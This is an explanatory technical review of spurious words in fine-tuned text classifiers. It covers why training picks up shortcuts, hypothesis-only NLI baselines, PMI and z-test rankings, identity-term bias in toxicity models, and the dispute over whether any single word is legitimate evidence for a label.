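# Spurious words in fine-tuned language models: how single tokens come to predict labels, and how they are found

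## What a spurious word is and why a model would use one

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or acceptable for an online comment. A spurious word correlates with a label in the classifier's training data but does not determine a text's label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the surname Spielberg as an example. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name occurs mostly in favourable ones. But the name expresses no praise, and a classifier that treats it as praise can misjudge unfavourable reviews of his films.

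Most research on spurious words concerns pretrained language models fine-tuned for classification. Fine-tuning is still the most accurate option for many tasks. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors of 24 recent papers with a model that needs no training, and the replacement matched or beat the original on only 12 of 46 test sets.

### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

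A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a Google model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into several. The spurious tokens that researchers study are usually whole words.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage uses no labeled text. For each token in a passage, the network learns to compute a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the token and its surroundings.

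Fine-tuning turns this network into a classifier. BERT puts a special marker in front of each text and uses the marker's vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model, to represent the whole text. Engineers add a classification head, a table of weights with one row per label, which converts the vector into a probability for each label. For a task with two labels, the head adds 1,536 weights to a network of 110 million. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights in both the network and the head.

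The adjustments serve to reduce a single number, the loss. For one text the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the goal of standard training as finding the weights θ that minimise the average

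(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the N training texts, the yᵢ are their labels, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason why a word and a label go together. Any feature of the text that brings the average down is a candidate for use.

### Two words with the same counts

Consider 100 film reviews, half of them positive. The words "performances" and "excellent" each occur in ten reviews, nine of which are positive.

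A model that has learned only that half of all reviews are positive gives every review a 0.5 probability of being positive, at a loss of 0.69 per review. Suppose it now raises the probability to 0.9 whenever a review contains "performances". Over the ten reviews with that word, the total loss falls from 6.9 to 3.3, even though the loss on the one negative review rises. Doing the same for "excellent" reduces the loss by exactly the same amount, because the calculation uses only the counts of positive and negative reviews, which are identical for the two words.

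A human reader would treat the two words differently. "Excellent" expresses a judgment, while "performances" names something that a reviewer may praise or condemn. The difference matters when a review contains the phrase "lackluster performances", an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, odds of nine to one give "performances" a weight of 2.2 (the natural logarithm of nine). If "lackluster" never occurred in the training reviews, its weight is zero, and the classifier assigns the phrase a 0.9 probability of being positive. A fine-tuned network may well get this phrase right, because pretraining has already given it some representation of "lackluster". But fine-tuning still encourages it to treat "performances" as a sign of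 a positive review.

Simple classifiers trained on real reviews do learn spurious associations. Wang and Culotta fitted a word-weight model to a collection of film reviews and found "spielberg" and "animated" among the strongly positive words, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The word "seagal", from the name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a stronger negative weight than "failure".

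The example raises three separate questions: whether the word correlates with the label in the data, whether the trained model relies on it, and whether it legitimately determines the label.

Correlation is a property of the dataset and can be measured by counting. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as correlated with a label if the label's probability, given the pattern, differs from its overall probability. They measure the strength of the correlation with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "performances", the odds of a positive review are 9 to 1 with the word and 41 to 49 without it, a ratio of 10.8.

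Counts over the data cannot establish that a particular trained model relies on a word. The same paper gives an example from MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this does not show that a BERT model trained on the dataset uses the word. Models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT exploited patterns associated with contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. In sentiment classification, they found no pattern that their models exploited. So a word like "performances" can correlate strongly with a label without harming a particular model. A model might also rely on a word that does not correlate with a label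 in the labelled data, because it may have learned the association in pretraining.

Whether a word is legitimate evidence for a label depends on the task and the language, and in practice people have to judge it. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Two annotators who applied this standard to individual words agreed on 96% of them. Some researchers dispute whether any single word can be legitimate evidence. A word that meets Wang and Culotta's standard is a genuine token, and a word that correlates with the label but fails the standard is a spurious token. A spurious pattern that a model uses is a shortcut.

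### Why training settles on the shortcut

The equal counts explain why a model might use "performances" as readily as "excellent", but not why it would keep using a spurious word when the rest of the review contains better evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes this partly to training, which picks any feature that is enough to separate the classes in the training data. The paper adds that the usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

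How much a model relies on a shortcut depends on how well the alternative predicts the label. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews. They corrupted 20% of the labels and inserted an artificial token, linked to the label, throughout each review. The token agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. The classifier was 81% accurate on data like the training set, but only 12% accurate when the researchers reversed the link. A rule that used only the token would have scored 80% in training and zero after the reversal, so the classifier had learned little more than that rule.

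The same team trained classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart from short biographies, with gender as the misleading cue. After the team reversed the link between gender and profession, accuracy averaged 28% for pairs with similar meanings, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58% for dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. Gender was the more useful signal in training when the professions were hard to tell apart by their content. In both experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the head, so the results isolate the effect of the loss but don't show what full fine-tuning would do.

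A model can rely on a shortcut even when the genuine evidence predicts the label perfectly and would be enough to bring the loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number always matched the label. Another matched it only 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier trained in the standard way reached 100% accuracy on these examples but scored below 40% on new data in which the large number matched the label only 10% of the time.

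Many rules fit the training data perfectly, and training favours one that uses the shortcut. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the rule with the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The shortcut, a feature of size ten, needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a score of 1, while the perfectly reliable feature, of size one, needs a weight of 1. The rule with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for the roughly 900 examples where it works and effectively memorises the remaining hundred or so by fitting their random noise. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens in their linear setting if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut is large enough. It is less clear how the result carries over to words, because a word in a neural network has no fixed size. A plausible reading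 is that a single surface word is a "large" feature compared with a judgement that the network has to assemble from a whole sentence.

### What a test set misses

Engineers usually check a classifier on a held-out test set, a part of the labelled data that they set aside at random before training, and count how many of its texts the model labels correctly. But a random split leaves the spurious correlation in both parts of the data. In another 100 reviews from the same source, "performances" would again occur in about ten, about nine of them positive, so a model that calls all ten positive would get about nine right. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one. As long as all the tests come from the same distribution, no score can distinguish the shortcut from the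 intended rule. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) likewise concludes that this type of evaluation has failed to identify the problem.

The worse model can even get the higher ordinary score. Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews for training so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on this biased selection and, for comparison, on an unbiased one.

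| Training data | Accuracy on reviews with the same bias | Accuracy on unbiased reviews containing "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Unbiased | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The model with the shortcut does slightly better on the biased test set, but on unbiased reviews it barely beats random guessing. A perfect link between word and label is an extreme case, but natural links can come close. In SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, Chew and colleagues found that 92% of the training sentences containing "spielberg" were labeled positive.

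A shift in the data exposes a shortcut because it breaks the link between the word and the label without changing what the texts mean. Engineers can also look for this effect within an existing test set. Wang and Culotta separate out a minority group, the texts in which a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg". Only one of the 100 reviews is negative and contains "performances", so a model that gets it wrong loses just one percentage point of overall accuracy. Many studies therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

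Testing a model on a dataset from another source may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on several datasets and by their measured dependence on known shortcuts. The accuracy ranking on the ordinary test set agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). For two of the outside datasets, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.09.

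### Two ways to judge a detection method

A drop in accuracy shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the word responsible. Methods for finding that word usually produce a ranked list of candidates, which can be judged in two quite different ways.

Precision at k is the share of the top k candidates that are spurious. If four of the top ten words are spurious, precision at 10 is 0.4. To judge whether a word is spurious, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, showed three annotators each candidate with sample sentences and asked whether the word determines the sentiment. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided the need for human judges by planting artificial shortcuts, so they knew the right answer in advance. Precision does not count the spurious words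 that a method misses.

Reliance is how much the model's prediction depends on the word. Researchers can estimate it with an interpretability method that gives each token an attribution score, a number for how much the token contributed to the prediction. They can also remove the word and run the model again. If the probability of "positive" for a review falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when "performances" is removed, the model relied heavily on that word in that review.

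Wang and colleagues report two figures for each list of words, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is precision, the share of the listed words that annotators call spurious, and the second is the average importance to the model of the words they confirmed. Ten words that annotators unanimously call spurious give a precision of 1 even if deleting all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. A list of words like "excellent", "boring" and "masterpiece" may contain the words that affect the model's predictions most, but its precision is zero.

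## Counting which words go with which labels, 2018 to 2020

The first large searches for spurious words looked in datasets rather than models. In 2018, two teams independently showed that the people who wrote the sentences in the best-known NLI datasets had left clues to the correct label, many of them single words.

NLI suits this kind of search because the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. "The man is asleep" follows from some premises, contradicts others and is neutral towards the rest. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always guesses the most common label. That guess is right about a third of the time in the Stanford dataset SNLI and its successor MNLI, because the three labels are roughly equally common in both.

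### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, but used a recurrent neural network. A classifier trained this way is now called a hypothesis-only baseline.

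| Dataset | Commonest label | Hypothesis only (Gururangan and colleagues) | Hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers had written. On several datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier did no better than that baseline.

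A high hypothesis-only score can also have causes other than spurious words. In one dataset, built by replacing words with paraphrases, the clue was bad grammar. Of the sentences that the classifier correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. In another dataset, the classifier could correctly label hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" from general knowledge.

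### What the crowdworkers wrote

Crowdworkers for SNLI saw a photo caption and were asked to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. This produced patterns that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts and attribute to the shortcuts people take when they have to write many sentences quickly.

In SNLI, words about negation or sleep often predict that a hypothesis contradicts its caption. In the sample that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Of the ten most common words that gave away a contradiction, three referred to sleep and four ("Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty") expressed negation. "Cat" was also on the list, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

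To write true sentences, workers generalised, so that a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". To write possibly true ones, they added details that did not follow from the caption, using words like "tall", "sad" and "because". The sample answers in the instructions may have encouraged this. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the true example was that there are animals outdoors, and the possible one was that some puppies are running to catch a stick. "Animal" and "outdoors" came to predict the entailment label, and clauses of purpose came to predict the neutral label.

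Replacing the crowdworkers with language models has made the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A hypothesis-only BERT then scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written original. "Swimming" occurred 16,281 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. The models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered. Still, the result suggests that the artifacts come from writing sentences to fit a given label, whether people or models write them.

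### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) gives the probability of the label when the word is present. PMI is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the label's overall probability. It is zero when the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the label.

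*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. The probability of contradiction given "nobody" is thus 2,368/2,381, or 0.995. Dividing this by the overall probability of contradiction, one third, gives 2.98, whose natural logarithm is 1.093.

With three equally common labels, the highest possible PMI is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.099. Every word that occurs only once in the dataset reaches this maximum with the label of the example it appears in. A misspelling that occurs once, in a contradiction, therefore ranks above "nobody", and a raw PMI ranking starts with a long list of words that are associated with a label only by chance.

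Smoothing corrects for this by adding imaginary observations. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero and barely changes those of common words. The table shows the effect on "nobody" and three invented words, with 100 added for each label and the overall probability kept at one third.

| Word | Pairs containing it | Contradictions among them | Raw PMI | Smoothed PMI |
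|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 2,368 | 1.093 | 1.016 |
| Invented, seen once | 1 | 1 | 1.099 | 0.007 |
| Invented, seen 30 times | 30 | 30 | 1.099 | 0.167 |
| Invented, very common | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0.300 | 0.296 |

Smoothing this heavily moves the word that matched its label by accident to the bottom of the ranking. But it also ranks a word whose thirty examples are all contradictions, which is almost certainly not luck, below one that is only mildly skewed.

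The other remedy is to ignore rare words. Poliak and colleagues excluded words that occurred fewer than five times and sorted the remaining give-away words by frequency, since a common word can affect more predictions. But a word unrelated to the label that occurs five times still has a 1 in 243 chance of appearing only in contradictions, and with about 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, some are likely to do so. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) criticised such cut-offs as arbitrary in *Competency Problems* and replaced them with a z-test, which accounts for both a word's skew and its frequency. Researchers were still comparing newer discovery methods with PMI in 2026.

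The hypothesis-only classifiers did well by combining many small clues, and no single word explains the 67%. "Nobody", for example, occurs in fewer than one in 200 SNLI pairs, so even a perfect rule about it would barely change a classifier's accuracy.

### Whether the models used the clues

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading NLI models that read both sentences. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

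None of the three was a fine-tuned pretrained model, but evidence about BERT soon followed. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, three points below untrained people. They attributed the whole result to statistical cues. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) reports that the strongest of these cues was the word "not". BERT did no better than chance on a version of the test without the cues.

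For NLI, the 2018 conclusion was too strong. Hard pairs are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must rely substantially on the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked 300 SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, most of them likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one hypothesis described a girl riding her ox in a desert. Moving the premise from a green field to the Sahara changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

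A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept predicting the old label. A fine-tuned RoBERTa predicted the new one in 73% of cases on average, against 91% accuracy on the ordinary test set. It did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and worst when a neutral pair became one (42%). So RoBERTa usually used the premise, but the artifacts may still have lowered its accuracy. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) studied the same question on more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on one part of the input varies between them.

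Serrano and colleagues found clear evidence that associations between words and labels affect fine-tuned models. For the 50 words most strongly associated with each SNLI label, they compared a large RoBERTa model's accuracy on test pairs where the word's usual label was correct with its accuracy on pairs where that label was wrong. The model did better on the first group, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. This establishes that an effect exists, but a p-value doesn't measure its size.

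In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing artifacts across labels, because deleting contradictions that contain "no" would turn "no" into a clue for the other labels. Serrano and colleagues also tested this remedy by giving some training examples more weight than others, which evened out the labels for thousands of words at once. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained. The reweighting had strengthened the association between labels and two-word sequences, which may have let the models learn the old clues in another form.

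### Identity words in toxicity data

At about the same time, engineers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion, found the same problem in their toxicity classifier, which gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a ratio of six, which corresponds to a PMI of 1.79. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Queer" and "homosexual" showed similar imbalances, while "atheist" and "feminist" showed none.

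The team then measured how much the model relied on identity terms. They wrote harmless templates ("I am a ...") and toxic ones ("I hate all ...") and filled them with 51 identity terms from a hand-made list, which produced 77,000 test sentences. Every term appeared in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. The team summed the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

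To reduce the imbalance, they added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the worst-affected terms. The summed gap fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while the classifier's performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the gap (77.72), so the improvement came from balancing the words, not from the extra data.

The Jigsaw team later criticized another of its own measures from this work, pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) explains that the measure can exaggerate or hide bias when some identities attract more toxic comments than others, as is normal in real data. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) collected 1.8 million comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* and had people mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Of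 the comments that mentioned homosexual people, 28.4% were toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments.

Their replacement measures use AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. One measure compares harmless comments that mention an identity with toxic comments that do not. On template sentences, the first public version of Jigsaw's classifier scored 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual", so more often than not it rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained with added harmless text, reached 0.84 and 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was clear only for short ones, so the template results overstated it. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) still uses these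 measures but aims to eliminate the hand-made list of terms.

### Learning to tell spurious words from genuine ones

Counting alone cannot separate words that express a label from words that merely occur with it. "Idiot" and "gay" can have similar label counts, just as "excellent" and "performances" did. In NLI, researchers could treat almost any strongly predictive word as suspect. In toxicity and sentiment data, the top-ranked words include both kinds, and Dixon and colleagues could separate them only because they already knew which words to look for.

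Wang and Culotta made the first attempt to learn which words determine a label and which only correlate with it. Their method comes from medical and social research, where investigators who cannot run an experiment compare each treated person with a similar untreated one. Here the "treatment" is the presence of a word. If a word determines the label, similar sentences without it should often have the opposite label.

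They began with an ordinary word-weight classifier and kept the words with the largest weights, about 270 to 370 per dataset. For each sentence s containing a candidate word w, they removed the word, took up to five words on either side and used BERT to turn this context into a vector. They then searched the other sentences for the most similar context, s*, that did not involve w. With positive sentences labelled 1 and negative ones −1, the estimated effect of the word over its N sentences is

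τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, a difference of 2. For "spielberg", the phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both came from positive sentences, so the difference was 0. If a word occurs in ten positive sentences, and seven of the matches are positive and three negative, its effect is 0.6.

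This estimate depends on close matches, which a small dataset may not contain for a given sentence. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, rather than just setting a threshold on τ. The classifier combined τ with other features, such as the average similarity of the matches and the effect among the five closest ones. For film reviews, the similarity of the matches carried more weight than τ.

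The table gives AUC, which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. For the transfer column, they trained the word classifier on the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Words labelled by people | AUC, same dataset | AUC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
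| Toxic comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the problem is hard because every candidate already had a strong correlation with a label. Transfer worked about as well as training on the same dataset in three cases and scored ten points lower in the fourth. Many of the mistakes involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

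Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. Performance on the minority group, where the spurious words predict the wrong label, rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews. Performance on the majority group, where these words help, fell by about 20%. Because the majority group was larger, performance on the two groups combined gradually declined. The classifier adds up word weights, and Wang and Culotta used BERT only to compare contexts, so the experiment provides no evidence about which words a fine-tuned BERT relies on.

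Later researchers still estimated a word's effect but questioned whether spurious words should be deleted. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, point to film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating can mislead a model when the text around it is negative, but it is useful when the text is ambiguous. Instead of classing each feature as spurious or genuine, they estimate how much it actually changes the label and train the model to give it that much influence, which may be none. On toxicity and film-review data, this improved both minority-group and overall accuracy compared with standard training.

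The main drawback of Wang and Culotta's method is that people have to label some words first. Two annotators sorted between 113 and 264 words for each dataset, and they sometimes disagreed because of unfamiliar slang. Transfer can save this work for a new dataset, but Wang and Culotta tried it only between closely related datasets (film and book reviews, and two collections of online comments). For an unfamiliar task, someone would still have to sort a hundred or more words by hand.

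## Can a single word ever be legitimate evidence for a label? The dispute of 2021 and 2022

Wang and Culotta asked annotators to separate spurious words from genuine ones, which assumes that some words are genuine. Gardner and colleagues rejected that assumption in 2021, arguing that if a task is supposed to require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. Several papers disputed this in 2022. The disagreement was mostly about what "spurious" should mean, and without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether a method for finding spurious words has found the right ones.

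### Competency problems

Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable. A competent reader still would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark. The reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues turn this observation into a condition on data. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. With two labels, the condition is

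p(y | x) = 0.5

for every word, where x now stands for the presence of the word and y for one of the labels. With three labels, as in SNLI, the probability is one third.

Real reviews violate this condition, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. They grant that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews accurately, but they want to know whether a model understands language. A model that relies on "amazing" has learned how reviewers tend to use the word, and it can score well on a test set with the same skew. The condition describes the data needed for a high score to be evidence of understanding. This way of thinking was already common in NLI, where hardly anyone regarded "cat" as a good reason to call a hypothesis a contradiction. Extending it to words like "amazing" provoked the replies.

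### From a biased writer to a skewed word

Gardner and colleagues explain why real datasets fail to meet the condition by modelling the writing of a dataset as a filter on unbiased examples. In their model, a writer draws examples from a source in which a given word appears equally often with positive and negative labels. If the word appears with the label that the writer doesn't associate with it, such as "amazing" in a negative review, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. The model is easy to analyse, but it is meant only to approximate the outcome of biased writing, not how people actually write.

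Let f be the share of unbiased examples that contain the word. With probability f/2, a draw contains the word and is positive, and the writer keeps it. With probability f/2, it contains the word and is negative, and the writer discards it with probability r. A draw therefore leads to a fresh start with probability fr/2. Let A be the probability that the example finally kept contains the word and is positive. Then

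A = f/2 + (fr/2)·A, which gives A = f/(2 − fr).

For kept examples that contain the word and are negative, the same reasoning gives

B = (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2)·B, so B = f(1 − r)/(2 − fr).

The share of positive examples among all those that contain the word is

p(y | x) = A/(A + B) = 1/(2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out, so the same bias skews rare and common words equally. The share rises from 0.5 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1. A writer who discards one in five negative uses of "amazing" (r = 0.2) produces a share of 1/1.8, or 0.556.

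In a dataset where the word occurs n times, the observed share p̂ scatters around p = 1/(2 − r) with variance p(1 − p)/n. (The formula printed in the paper has a stray square, which doesn't affect the test below.) Collecting more examples from the same writers reduces the scatter, but the share settles at 0.556 instead of 0.5.

### A test that takes frequency into account

To decide whether a skew is more than luck, Gardner and colleagues compute a standard z-statistic:

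z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the share expected without bias, and z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and p₀. Even if none of SNLI's roughly 28,000 words were biased, a test at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested and raises the threshold for z from 2.33 to about 4.96.

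The table applies this threshold to a word with r = 0.2 in a task with two labels.

| Occurrences | Share needed to pass the test | z at a share of 0.556 | PMI at a share of 0.556 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.748 | 1.1 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 0.578 | 3.5 | 0.105 |
| 2,000 | 0.555 | 5.0 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.525 | 11.1 | 0.105 |

The bias is undetectable at 100 occurrences and reaches the threshold at about 2,000. PMI is the same in every row because it depends only on the share.

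The z-test also deals with the rare words that distort a raw PMI ranking. In SNLI, where p₀ is one third, a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a z of 1.4 and fails the test. A word whose thirty examples are all contradictions has a z of 7.7 and passes. But z depends on how often a word occurs as well as how strong its skew is. A word with 20,000 examples, 45% of them contradictions, has a z of 35 and ranks far above the word with thirty.

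For the same reason, a larger dataset will contain more significant skews even if its writers are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random sample of about a quarter of the data had far fewer skewed words than the full set. The number of words that pass the test is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's bias, except when comparing datasets of the same size.

### Skewed words in SNLI and in the models trained on it

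Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words in the full SNLI dataset than a PMI analysis would suggest. Some were familiar, such as "nobody". Others were function words that were only slightly skewed but occurred very often. "For" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, which fits the purpose clauses that crowdworkers added to their "possibly true" sentences. "There" had the highest z-statistic for entailment.

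Gardner and colleagues also tested a grammatical task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase belongs to "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". The features were verb-preposition pairs. Some pairs almost always had the same label, and they concede that not all of these are artifacts. After "have", for instance, a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, because English grammar hardly allows anything else. This exception is small, but it shows that a simple feature can determine a label when grammar prevents the context from changing it.

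To find out whether the skews affect models, they fed single words to RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the small NLI dataset RTE, and to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, among those that occurred at least 20 times. They entered each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. The table shows how much higher the model's average probability for the label was with the high-scoring words than with the low-scoring ones.

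| Model and dataset | Label | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RTE | Entailment | 2.2 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 |

Gardner and colleagues attribute the small effect on RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's. They chose single-word inputs because swapping words in real sentences would have turned most of the sentences into nonsense. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently within a sentence. The probe measures which label a model tends to predict from one word alone, but real inputs nearly always contain other information.

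### Words that correlate by chance

A word can also occur more often with one label even when nobody was biased. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "definitely", which may by chance occur more often in the positive reviews of a particular dataset.

Their model has D words of text and V different words that are equally likely under both labels, each with a probability of at most p. They count a word as spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of such words is at least

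V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a million words of text contain 10,000 uninformative words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then σ is 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 picks out words that are at least 22% more frequent in positive texts, and the formula gives at least 228 of them. This is a loose lower bound. With equal amounts of text in both classes, the variance in their derivation is four times as large, which raises the estimate to about 1,600.

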